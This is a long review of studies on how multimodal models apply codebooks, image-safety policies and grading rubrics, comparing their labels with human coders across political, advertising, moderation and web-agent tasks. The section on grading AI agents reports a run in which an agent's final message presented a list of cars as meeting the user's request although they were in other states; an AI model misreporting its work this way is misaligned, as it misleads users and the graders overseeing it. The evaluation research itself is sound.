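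Their argument about ambiguity is convincing. If two people who know the project disagree about whether a frame is interacting, there is no correct answer for a larger model to find. But the captioned frame raises a different issue, because a coder who turns "typically" into "always" has misread the instruction. Models may well get better at following instructions even if the concepts stay ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that, with text, two small models got worse with a longer codebook while most recent ones improved. One of those two was Mistral 7B, and LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B uses a version of the same language model.

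Nobody seems to have repeated the four-prompt comparison with a current model. Ancis and colleagues cite the study but did not compare shorter and longer definitions.

*From Codebooks to VLMs* (Prasse, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with newer models. The researchers used 1,038 images from posts about climate change on X, which experts had coded on five questions, and compared prompts that gave only category names with prompts that added explanations and examples. They calculated the share of images coded correctly within each category and averaged it across categories, so a model could not do well just by choosing the most common answer. They also tried five paraphrases of each prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues used a single wording for each version, so their result is less likely to come from one odd phrase.

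| Question about the image | Examples of categories | Effect of explanations and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of climate change | Drought, floods, economic consequences | Gain of about 30 percentage points |
| Climate action | Protest, politics, sustainable energy | Clear gain |
| Animals | Polar bear, pets, fish | Clear gain |
| Setting | Indoor space, desert, ocean or coast | Clear gain |
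| Type of image | Photo, meme, infographic | Best with the short prompt |

The human codes were more reliable than in the depression study. On the images that two experts coded independently for this project, kappa was between 0.84 and 0.89 for every question. Prasse and colleagues do not name the model used in this comparison, so we cannot tell from the result how the benefit of more detailed definitions depends on a model's size.

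Prasse and colleagues suggest that the types of image need no explanation because their names are clear enough. That would also explain much of the result for the depression videos, where the only substantial gain was for the concept the model had misunderstood without a definition. It does not explain why added text would make the coding worse. A definition of "meme" might have excluded unusual memes, as "slides or graphics" seemed to exclude a caption, but Prasse and colleagues added explanations and examples together and did not test whether the examples made the coding worse.

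## Newer multimodal models coding campaign images, advertisements and WhatsApp posts

The model that coded the depression videos was small, and a stronger one might need less help from a definition or make better use of it. In three studies, stronger models from 2024 or 2025 coded social science material. *GPT-4o for Visual Political Communication* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2025) tests how one model sorts German campaign images. *Evaluating AI models for food and alcohol advertisement classification against human benchmarks* (Gitu, Cerina and colleagues, 2026) compares four models with dietitians and crowd workers. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (Nemani and Garimella, 2026) uses several models to label WhatsApp posts from the 2024 Indian election.

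None of the three studies cleanly tests definition detail:

| | Campaign images | Advertisements | WhatsApp posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the amount of detail vary? | Partly, along with the layout | No | Only through automatic rewriting for a small text model |
| Did people and models have the same instructions? | Under one of three prompts | Nearly | Unclear, and people also saw the surrounding chat |
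| Do the figures correct for chance? | For people only | Yes, alongside raw figures | For people only |

The climate-image experiment by Prasse and colleagues is still the most direct test with recent models. Explanations and examples helped with four out of five questions, while asking models to reason step by step lowered their performance. The researchers recommend a separate prompt for each question, with less text for simpler ones. They mention that an earlier project, *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025), compared short, medium and long descriptions of how news can frame an issue. That project concluded that models are highly sensitive to prompting and rely too much on surface features of pictures.

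### A decision tree for campaign images

The campaign images come from Instagram posts and stories that eight parties and 14 leading candidates published shortly before the 2021 German federal election. Coders sorted each image into one of seven types: campaign event, individual voter contact, campaign material, media work, behind the scenes, collage, or "social media moderation", in which someone talks casually to the camera.

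In two test runs with an early manual, human-human alpha was only 0.37 and 0.29. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues then replaced the choice between image types with nine yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Coders first decide whether the image is a composite of text, pictures and logos. If it isn't, they decide whether it shows a politician interacting with people offstage, then whether it shows a stage or a political speech, and so on. Alpha for the nine questions ranged from 0.66 (behind the scenes) to 0.86 (campaign material) and averaged 0.76.

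The order of the questions determines how mixed cases are coded. A photograph of a candidate taking selfies with voters next to the stage could be voter contact or a campaign event, but it is coded as voter contact because that question comes first. Some questions also contain exclusions. For example, interviews and TV debates do not count as campaign events.

The improvement is probably smaller than these alphas suggest, because the later ones measure agreement on single questions, not on the final type. Coders must answer eight questions before classifying an image as "behind the scenes". If two coders agreed on each answer 90 per cent of the time, independently, they would agree on all eight for only 43 per cent of such images. The study's figures do not capture how disagreements accumulate in this way, because three people answered each question and their majority answer determined the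 next one. The researchers also dropped a type, "supporter", after one question in a small trial reached an alpha of only 0.24, and a researcher was always present to answer the coders' questions.

### Three prompts for GPT-4o

GPT-4o coded the images under three prompts, each with the same three example images per type. The first, a flat prompt, described the types in random order. The second gave the decision tree in words. The third used the human coders' manuals, one question at a time, which took two to eight requests per image. The table shows F1 scores against the human majority codes.

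| Type | Images | Flat descriptions | Tree in one prompt | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign event | 349 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Collage | 316 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Individual voter contact | 107 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Media work | 78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Social media moderation | 55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Campaign material | 40 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Behind the scenes | 34 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

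The model matched the human codes for 81 per cent of images with the flat prompt and 82 per cent with the tree, a difference of about ten images. The flat descriptions followed the tree's questions, so the model benefited from the work that had gone into them, and the result doesn't show that people need a tree and models don't. A prompt that used the early manual, which had produced little agreement between human coders, would have been a more informative comparison.

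The third prompt had the most detailed instructions and the lowest match, 77 per cent. But it also changed the procedure, and one wrong answer sends an image down the wrong branch. Under this prompt, the model put 93 images in "Review", a category for images that the tree cannot place, compared with 34 under the flat prompt and 21 under the tree. Without the images in Review, the match was 82 per cent for the third prompt and 83 per cent for the tree.

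These percentages do not correct for chance, but the number of images of each type allows a rough correction. If the model used each type about as often as people did, it would match them by chance on about 26 per cent of images, so a match of 82 per cent corresponds to an alpha of about 0.76. That is good for a choice between seven types, although the test left out images that people had been unsure about or had sent to Review.

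Achmann-Denkler and colleagues suggest letting the model code campaign events and collages, about two-thirds of the images, and having people code the rest. The "behind the scenes" type had the lowest F1 under every prompt, and people also disagreed most on the question about that type.

### One answer or several

The food study used 1,000 Facebook advertisements from Belgian brands. About 600 crowd workers coded five advertisements each, and three dietitians each coded the same 400. Gitu and colleagues describe typical agreement for all pairs of coders together, people and models alike:

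| Question | Possible answers | Typical agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is there alcohol? | 2, choose one | Above 0.95 |
| Who is the target group? | 3, choose one | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| What type of advertisement is it? | 9, choose one | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Which premium offers does it make? | 10, choose any | Overlap of 0.65 to 0.80, alpha of about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Which marketing strategies does it use? | 11, choose any | Overlap of 0.4 to 0.6, alpha often below 0.4 |
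| Which foods does it show? | 18 or 26 (the article gives both), choose any | Overlap of 0.4 to 0.6, alpha often below 0.4 |

The researchers report raw agreement and Gwet's AC1 for the first three questions. For the other three, they needed measures that count partial matches. If one coder ticks "discount" and "contest" and another ticks only "discount", they share one of the two ticked answers, so their overlap is 0.5. Ordinary alpha would count this as a complete disagreement, but the version used here counts it as one-sixth of a complete disagreement, because one coder's answers include all of the other's.

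Two of the dietitians had an alpha of 0.04 when coding marketing strategies. Crowd workers with the same definitions and examples agreed with each other more. The dietitians were recent nutrition graduates with no training in marketing, and Gitu and colleagues think this explains their poor agreement. Agreement therefore depends on more than a codebook's wording, even when the codebook defines every category.

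Gitu and colleagues call GPT-4o statistically indistinguishable from the dietitians. In at least 95 per cent of their resamples of the advertisements, the model's agreement with the dietitians' consensus on the three multiple-answer questions fell within the range of the individual dietitians' own agreement with it. This test is easy to pass when the dietitians disagree widely with each other, although each dietitian had an advantage because they had helped form the consensus. The model in the TikTok study by Ancis and colleagues also agreed with an expert about as little as the experts agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.40.

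The researchers recommend automating all three single-answer questions after a small local check. That is reasonable for the alcohol question. But coders typically agreed on the type of advertisement only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, so a model's ability to match them is weak grounds for automating that question.

### Why models seldom answer "none"

In the food study, all four models coded advertisements as having no premium offer, no marketing strategy or no applicable food less often than the human consensus did. Gemma 3 chose "none" 12 percentage points less often for offers and 14 points less often for strategies. The models identified ready-made meals 13 to 22 points more often than the human consensus, and also identified limited editions and events too often.

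The format may partly explain this. People ticked the categories that applied from a list, while the models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category. If a model wrongly answers yes to 2 per cent of such questions, and its errors are independent, ten questions about offers will lead it to find at least one offer in 18 per cent of the advertisements that have none. Asking first whether there is any offer would help, but Gitu and colleagues did not test this. The models also had no "other" option, so they may have put unusual offers under "limited edition".

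Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) had a model classify the dramatic conflict in each video, with "No Overt Conflict" as one option. In 86 per cent of the disagreements, the model named a specific conflict, such as a quest, where people had seen none. Human coders did little better with the study's more theoretical questions. Their alpha was 0.12 for the group of questions that included dramatic conflict, and 0.07 for the question of which dramatic element, such as the act or the agent, dominates a video.

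The models in the food study also judged more advertisements to be aimed at children than the dietitians did, and chose "adult" 10 to 15 percentage points less often. If two coders differ by 10 points in how often they use a category, they disagree on at least 10 per cent of items. This is hard to reconcile with the article's summary, which reports that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each had over 90 per cent agreement with the dietitians on questions like this one. Three of the four models also missed many cartoon and brand characters, so these characters probably do not explain why the models judged more advertisements to be aimed at children.

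### Political posts and casteist posts

More than 3,000 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated WhatsApp data to the third study. Forty local coders labelled 16,379 texts, images and videos, with at least three coders per item. Alpha between the human coders was between 0.3 and 0.5 for most labels, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. Different models coded the texts, images and videos, so differences in results between media could be due to the difficulty of the medium or the ability of the model.

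| Label | F1 | F1 after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| News | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Religious | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Hateful | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Health advice | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Anti-Muslim | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Misleading claim | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Casteist | 0.16 | 0.33 |

"Balancing" means adding artificial examples of the rare category when training a classifier. The article is inconsistent on this point, because according to its methods section the researchers trained no model on the human labels. The scores may therefore not measure how well the models followed their prompts.

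Nemani and Garimella conclude that models can handle broad categories like politics but not socially sensitive ones, which depend on implication and local knowledge. But much of this pattern could arise because the sensitive categories are rarer. There were about two non-political posts for every political one, but 55 non-casteist posts for every casteist one. A coder who was equally good at both categories, finding 80 per cent of the posts in each and wrongly including 10 per cent of the others, would have an F1 of 0.79 for political posts and 0.22 for casteist ones. That gap is slightly larger than the observed one.

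Caste still has the lowest score after balancing, which supports their explanation. The models also did better on posts that people had forwarded many times, perhaps because their message is more explicit. A test using only viral posts would therefore overstate how well the models do on other posts.

### What better wording might have settled

Nemani and Garimella also tried to improve the prompts with a program that rewrites instructions and tests them on labelled examples, about 5,000 per task. This brought no meaningful gain, and they conclude that the wording of the prompt is not what limits performance.

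The test is too narrow for that conclusion because it used only Qwen2.5-7B, a small text model, to both write and follow the instructions. In the tutoring project, experts' rulings on disputed cases improved the codebook, while a model's own rewriting did not. The people who labeled the WhatsApp posts also often disagreed with each other, which limits how much any prompt could raise the model's agreement with their labels.

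One of the printed examples shows how a ruling on a specific topic could help. A viral message complains that "General Category" students suffer while "Reserved Category" students get easy access to colleges and jobs, and ends by calling on readers to save the country from "reservation termites". In India, reservations are quotas largely for disadvantaged castes. The prompt defines any explicit or implicit reference to caste as casteist, yet the automated label was "false". Adding a sentence stating that posts about reservations refer to caste would settle this case and probably many others.

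The automated label for hateful content was also "false", possibly because of the definition. It lists race, religion, gender and several other characteristics but not caste, so a coder could follow it exactly and still not label the word "termites" as hateful.

Adding caste to the list would be easy, but filling other gaps requires choosing a standard. Nemani and Garimella considered some content clearly hateful that their local coders treated as ordinary. As in the hate speech experiments, whether a stricter rule would help depends on whether the labels should follow one standard or record local opinion.

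### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Researchers often need only the share of items in a category, and Prasse and colleagues argue that models can recover such overall patterns even when their coding of individual images is only moderately accurate. This works if the errors cancel, as when a model wrongly adds ten images to a category and wrongly leaves out ten others.

In the food study, the errors often did not cancel out, so a health agency that relied on the models would overestimate how many advertisements show ready-made meals. Pipal and colleagues also found that 45 per cent of the estimated shares were more than ten percentage points away from the human-coded ones, even with the form of input, such as the video itself or a transcript, that gave each model its highest F1. Unclear definitions cannot explain all of this, because trained coders had reached alphas of 0.82 to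 1.00 in a pretest with the codebook for the news videos.

If a model overestimates the share of ready-made meals by 15 points every year, its figure for each year is wrong but the trend is right. But the bias may change over time. A model that confuses events with limited editions, or codes either where there is none, could produce an apparent change in marketing when only the style of the advertisements has changed.

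## Safety policies applied to images

A platform has to keep or remove each image, so errors matter even if they cancel out in the total, which may be all a researcher needs. The platform decides using a content policy, which is a codebook with two main categories, allowed and forbidden. When a multimodal model applies the policy, the model is the coder.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, tested how well models can apply a safety policy to images without training on human-labelled examples. Their policy, which they call a constitution, has 14 rules about nudity, sexual poses, injuries and death. They rewrote the subjective rules to describe things a coder can observe, then had models check each rule in small steps.

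### A rule about legs, before and after

A language model rated the objectivity of each rule from 1 to 10. Seven of the 14 rules scored below 9, and the researchers had them revised until they reached 9. The ratings are a little unstable, since the rule against images of people taking a shower or bath scored 10 in the original policy and 9 in the new one with the same wording.

Wang and colleagues compared the old and new wording for only one rule, about people in swimwear or underwear:

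| | Vague version | Observable version |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule forbids | Legs spread "in a suggestive way" | Legs spread "by an angle exceeding 90 degrees" |
| Length of the full rule | 33 words | 33 words |
| Objectivity rating | 6 | 9 |
| Match with the labels | 74% | 98% |

The new ending resolves a question that coders previously had to decide for themselves. The two versions are equally long, so the gain cannot come from added text.

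However, each version had its own test images. The researchers used an image generator to produce 50 images that broke the rule and 50 that came close but complied, and took the labels from the prompts. For the vague version, the correct answer therefore depended on what the generator draws when asked for a suggestive pose.

The images for the observable version were also easier to classify than "came close" implies. The prompts for permitted images describe, for example, someone standing by a lake in swim trunks with one foot slightly forward, and someone in shorts sitting cross-legged in a park. None of these prompts describes a pose just under the limit, so a model that cannot tell 80 degrees from 100 could still have scored 98 per cent. A better comparison would apply both rules to the same images, labelled by people.

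### What an angle misses

The observable rule allows a suggestive pose at 60 degrees and forbids a swimmer from stretching before a race. Other rewritten rules also changed which images the policy forbids:

| Subject | Original rule forbids | Rewritten rule forbids | A case that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending over | Poses that accentuate the buttocks | Buttocks level with the torso or higher | A gardener weeding in loose overalls is now forbidden. |
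| Two people on a bed | Lying next to someone | Lying on a bed and touching | A couple lying side by side without touching is now allowed. |
| Chest | Not wearing a top that covers the breasts | Any uncovered part of a woman's breast | A low-cut evening dress is now forbidden. |

Some of these rules became narrower and others broader. Coders may well find the new rules easier to apply, but a high score shows only that a model can apply them, and they may not closely match what the platform wanted to remove.

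The researchers asked InternVL2-76B, the largest model they tested, only whether an image contained content "not appropriate for public viewing". It flagged three of the 50 images that broke the 90-degree rule, and none of those that showed two people touching on a bed. The model may be too lenient, or most of these images may not bother anyone. Ratings from people who had not read the rules could show which explanation is right.

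For the gore rule, the same vague question led the model to flag every image of a fatal injury and none of the permitted images made for that rule. For four of the 14 rules, its answers to this question matched the labels one to four percentage points better than the researchers' full method did, although the full method also had to name the right rule. A detailed rule adds little when the everyday meaning of "inappropriate" already covers the case, much as a full codebook added little for promises in chat messages.

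Wang and colleagues argue that a subjective concept can be broken down into several objective ones, and their policy uses several rules for sexual content. This works for poses that the policy writer has thought of. A platform may have good reason to accept some errors from such rules, because a user can check whether an angle breaks a rule and appeal, but can hardly disprove that an image is "suggestive". The platform should still test validity separately, by having people pick out the suggestive images in a sample and counting how many the rules catch.

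### One condition at a time

The full method, called CLUE, first uses a small, fast model to discard rules that have nothing to do with the image. It then splits each remaining rule into conditions. For the rule on fatal injuries, the model answers three questions:

1. Is a person or an animal visible?
2. Does the body have visible, bloody injuries?
3. Do the injuries suggest imminent death?

The image breaks the rule only if every answer is yes. The third question still requires judgement, but the model now answers it separately from the other two.

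Models are also biased towards certain answers. InternVL2-76B often gave "yes" a probability below one half on the third question even when the image showed a fatal injury, apparently because the text alone makes such a scene seem unlikely. CLUE therefore repeats the question without the image and measures how much the image changes the probability. If the result is still unclear, the model reasons at length before answering.

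| Step | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Discarding irrelevant rules | Removes 67% of the rules and keeps 96.6% of those that the images break |
| Splitting rules into conditions | Accuracy rises from 82.7% to 87.4% for InternVL2-8B and from 82.2% to 86.2% for LLaVA-v1.6-34B |
| Judging by corrected probabilities | Accuracy rises from 66.6% to 87.4% for InternVL2-8B |

The largest of these gains has nothing to do with the policy's wording. It comes from a better way of reading the model's answers.

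The main test used about 1,400 generated images, half of which broke a rule:

| Model | Vague question, no policy | Whole policy in one prompt | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 74.4% | 68.0% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 57.6% | 65.9% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 75.1% | 66.6% | 86.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 71.8% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

Giving the models all 14 observable rules at once helped two of them and hurt the other two in opposite ways. Qwen2-VL-7B found 37 per cent of the violations, down from 55 per cent. LLaVA-v1.6-34B found 80 per cent either way, but its accuracy implies that the share of permitted images it wrongly flagged rose from about 30 to 47 per cent. As in the studies of prompts with many instructions, good rules did not guarantee that a model would apply them all.

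CLUE did better with every model, but it took 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B and 102 seconds on four processors with InternVL2-76B. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a later moderation model that also matches content against the active rules one by one.

### Labels from one source

These percentages measure accuracy against labels that come only from the prompts used to generate the images. With half the images in each category, 94.8 per cent corresponds to an alpha of about 0.90 between the model and the labels. Wang and colleagues removed images that did not fit their prompts, but they report no agreement between human coders, so the result does not show that two people would agree as often.

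Automatic labels can differ noticeably from human judgement. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three people judged each of 1,000 generated images, and the automatic labels matched the majority judgement for 81 per cent of the images. The labels in Wang and colleagues' test probably contain fewer errors, since a model that never saw the prompts matched nearly 95 per cent of them.

Studies of other safety material give a rough idea of how well people agree. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether to allow, warn, review or refuse in 27,819 multimodal cases, and they agreed on 85.5 per cent of them. The published counts imply an alpha between 0.74 and 0.77. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), people with a background in AI safety reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 on one group of tasks and 0.69 on another. They agreed less about maliciously edited images, with an average pairwise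 kappa of 0.63, because the intention behind a small edit is hard to infer from the result. A longer policy would not make this intention, which is latent content, visible to coders.

### The same image under another policy

A coder that follows a policy should change its answer when the policy changes. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this. Its prompt contains a policy with nine categories, each listing what an image should not contain and what it can contain. For instance, an image should not promote alcohol but can show a weapon in a legal and safe setting.

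To test LlavaGuard, the researchers took images that broke the policy and changed the policy to allow the whole category, which made "safe" the correct answer. The larger model changed its answer correctly for about 89 per cent of these images, as calculated from its published scores. It also found 91 per cent of the unsafe images, so it was not just calling everything safe.

The second figure is essential because every change in this test is from unsafe to safe. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a moderation model from Meta, found fewer than 1 per cent of the unsafe images, yet its scores imply that it got almost all the changed cases right. Switching off a whole category is also a much simpler change than moving a boundary within one.

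People labelled Helff and colleagues' images, but the study doesn't report how well the labellers agreed with each other. Three colleagues later reviewed 105 images each and accepted 88 per cent of the model's safety ratings. They saw the model's answer and reasons before deciding, which probably raised that figure.

LlavaGuard did worse when other researchers wrote the policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had people label the same images under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that forbids even a kiss. Under the most permissive policy, every image was safe, but the larger LlavaGuard model labelled only 49 per cent of them safe. Under the strictest, 59 per cent were unsafe, and the model's F1 was 0.65, lower than the 0.74 it would have scored by flagging every image.

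In one example, the policy explicitly allowed historical displays of firearms. QwenGuard, a related model trained on the LlavaGuard data, still rejected an image of an old revolver in what looked like a museum case.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, pairing 265 images with varying combinations of 28 policies. Suppose a photograph shows a recognisable face, which a policy for sharing personal photos allows but a policy for street maps forbids. A model gets credit for such a pair only if it allows the image under the first policy and blocks it under the second.

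| Model | Single decisions correct | Both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for the task | 78.1% | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get about 50 per cent of single decisions and 25 per cent of pairs right. Always giving the same answer would get half of the single decisions right but none of the pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results were close to this second pattern, so it was mostly judging the image and ignoring the policy.

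One policy, for a page where users upload proof of identity, reverses the usual meaning of "unsafe". It blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card, including landscapes and photographs of food. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92 per cent of questions about this policy correctly, GPT-5.4 51 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 17 per cent and PolicyShiftGuard-7B 15 per cent. The last model had been trained on many policies but did not learn to follow one so unlike the rest. Category names can override definitions in much the same way.

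The labels in this test also came from models. Three models answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows a licence plate, and a program applied the policy to the majority answers. The models were unanimous on 97.5 per cent of the answers. This is agreement between models, and it is probably high partly because most images contain few of the listed things. People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88 to 90 per cent of the time, but Song and colleagues do not report how often those people agreed with each other.

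Song and colleagues describe the 53 questions as about observable facts, but one asks whether the image contains a sexually suggestive action, with spread legs among its examples. The program applies its rules exactly, but one of its inputs still depends on a vague judgement.

### Advice on the length of a policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers a model that classifies text rather than images, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words. It warns that a shorter policy may lack detail and a longer one may confuse the model, but adds that the model can still give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens.

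The guide attributes its recommended range for policy length to "early testing", but it shows no results for policies of different lengths and tells developers to experiment. It also gives no evidence that the same range suits a multimodal model.

Some of its other suggestions fit the evidence from images better. It recommends short examples from both sides of a boundary and advises against words like "generally" and "usually". "Typically", which the model may have misread in the study of depression videos, is a similar word.

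The guide also reports that putting several policies in one prompt causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results for such prompts: the larger model judged every policy correctly 46.3 per cent of the time, and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. A model can score this low while judging most individual policies correctly. These figures do not compare long policies with short ones, so they cannot confirm the recommended length even for text.

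## Rubrics applied to recordings of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that operates a browser or another program by itself, clicking and typing to complete a user's request. Researchers often have a multimodal model grade the agent's work using a rubric that defines success. Grading an agent can require judging a hundred images, whereas applying a content policy usually requires judging only one.

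### What the grader receives

At each step of a task, software saves a screenshot, the agent's action and often the agent's stated reason for it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) also includes a text version of each page. The full record of one attempt at a task is called a run. The grader receives the user's request, the list of actions and some or all of the screenshots, and answers "success" or "failure".

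Some graders also read the agent's final message to the user, which can mislead them. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the user wanted cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. The agent's final message presented a list as if it met the request, but the cars were in places such as Wisconsin and California.

### A flight search under two rules

One of the tasks that Xue and colleagues used is to find United or American flights from London to New York that arrive between 8 and 11 pm. The shortest rubric is the question that Lù and colleagues put to their graders: "Was the sequence of actions below successful in achieving the goal?" WebJudge, the grader that Xue and colleagues built, has more detailed rules. For this task, they amount to roughly the following:

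| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Airline | The results show only United or American flights. |
| Route | The search is for flights from London to New York. |
| Arrival time | The filter covers exactly 8 to 11 pm. A wider or narrower range is a failure. |
| Result | A screenshot shows the filtered list. |

Suppose the agent sets the filter to 7 to 11 pm, and most of the listed flights land after 8. Under the one-line rule, a grader could reasonably pass the run, because the user can see the flights they asked for. Under the detailed rubric, the run fails. (OpenAI's agent Operator really did fail this task by setting the time slider wrongly.)

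Like the observable rules for images, the detailed version is easier to apply but may miss what the user cares about. WebJudge also marks an agent as failing if it filters for items under $25 when the user asked for items under $50. That judgment makes sense if the user wants to see every option, but not if they want one cheap item.

Other rubrics award points. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to know the price of a window seat on direct flights from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent can earn two points for running the search, seven for finding out whether direct flights exist and four for reporting the price. The points for the price count only if direct flights exist, so an agent that correctly reports that there are none can still get full marks.

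In the run shown, the agent earned 10 of 13 points (77 per cent) and missed the 80 per cent pass mark because it got only one of the four points for the price. If the price had been worth three points, the same work would have earned 10 of 12 and passed. This score measures how well the agent worked, and a separate yes-or-no grade records whether the user got what they wanted.

### Three comparisons with people

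Each of the three studies compared its graders' judgments with people's. The table shows Lù and colleagues' best one-line grader, Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, and WebJudge.

| | One-line rule, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that people graded | 1,302 | About 1,800 | 140 and 106 |
| People per run | Mostly one of six experts | At least two | Not stated for the 140; at least two for the 106 |
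| Human-human agreement | 89% on one subset | Not reported | 80% on the 106 (kappa 0.57) |
| Model-human agreement | 86% (alpha 0.66) | 86% (alpha 0.69) | 81% and 88% (kappa 0.64 and 0.58) |
| Failed runs graded as successes | 13% | 9% | 1% and 8% |
| Successful runs graded as failures | 17% | 23% | 32% and 31% |

(The alphas and the first two columns' error rates follow from published figures. The model results in the first column cover 1,106 test runs.)

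The columns come from different tasks and different human graders, so they don't show which grader is best. Lù and colleagues considered their graders unreliable because at least 30 per cent of the runs each grader passed had actually failed. But this figure depends heavily on the share of runs that succeed, which was only 27 per cent in their test. If half the runs had succeeded and the error rates were the same, only about 14 per cent of the runs the best grader passed would have been failures.

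### The same runs with short and detailed rules

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on the runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, using the same version of GPT-4o. This gives a rough comparison between a one-line rule and a detailed procedure, although neither study presents it as one. WebJudge lists the task's key points, selects relevant screenshots, and then applies its grading rules. The one-line grader saw only the last screenshot.

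| Grader | Failures passed, of 811 | Successes failed, of 295 | Alpha with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule, GPT-4o | 111 | 58 | 0.63 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 75 | 85 | 0.63 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o with a trained screenshot selector | 55 | 124 | 0.55 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 31 | 154 | 0.50 |

(The counts and alphas follow from the published precision and recall.)

With GPT-4o, the detailed procedure made the grader stricter but did not raise its overall agreement with the experts. The comparison may favour the one-line grader because the experts answered the same one-line question. Someone who mainly wants to avoid counting failures as successes would still prefer WebJudge.

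A program that checks the result against a fixed answer can be even stricter. For a question about the closest national park to Maine's largest city, one such program accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave that answer. Across the test runs, these programs missed 44 per cent of the successes.

### Better screenshots and stronger models

Xue and colleagues found that, on their own tasks, WebJudge agreed with people more than older graders did. With o4-mini as the model for both graders, agreement was 86 per cent for WebJudge and 79 per cent for WebVoyager, which looks at all the screenshots and the agent's final message. The gain could come from WebJudge's key points, its rules, its choice of screenshots or the absence of the final message, and they did not test WebJudge without its key points.

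They changed the screenshot selection separately, by training a small model to do it. Agreement rose from 85.7 to 87.0 per cent, and rose for all three agents whose runs they had kept out of the training. But on the runs from Lù and colleagues, the same selector lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the experts. Better selection probably matters most for long runs. As Operator's runs grew longer, agreement fell sharply for graders that used every screenshot or only the last one, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

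More evidence can also hinder an AI judge. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only the final screenshot, 65 per cent of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 62 per cent when it also had the text version of the page. The difference is small, but the extra text didn't help.

Rosset and colleagues separated out the effect of a stronger model by rerunning two older graders with GPT-5.2, the model behind their own. These are the results for their 140 runs:

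| Grader | Model | Kappa with people | Failures passed | Successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

The newer model passed far fewer failed runs but rejected many more successful ones, and WebJudge's agreement with people fell. A newer model does not always have this effect. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 86 per cent agreement for a grader similar to WebJudge that uses Qwen3.5-27B. In 150 runs, the grader passed seven failures and rejected 14 successes, almost the same balance of errors as WebJudge with o4-mini.

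Extra strictness comes partly from general definitions that don't specify how serious a defect must be to count as a failure. Rosset and colleagues found that their grader failed many runs over trivial points, such as an unproven remark that most courses on a website are free to audit. They added a rule to separate such "nitpicks" from critical failures, and report that rules like this greatly improved agreement.

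The paper attributes the Universal Verifier's remaining advantage in one passage to its screenshot selection, and in another to its rubric and scoring procedure. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the older graders were never tested with the new rubric, nor the Universal Verifier with the old screenshots.

### Useful items and invented ones

A longer rubric can be worse if it requires things the user did not want. In one example from Rosset and colleagues, the user wanted to find a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric written by a model also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The improved rubric dropped these three items and raised the score to 5 out of 6, a pass. The researchers estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their gains in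 agreement, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

They also had different models apply the same rubrics. Kappa was 0.54 with GPT-4o and 0.74 with GPT-5.1. Letting each model write its own rubric instead changed kappa by at most 0.07, about as much as it varied between repeated runs of the same prompts. But all the models wrote their rubrics under the same instructions, so this does not compare short rubrics with long ones.

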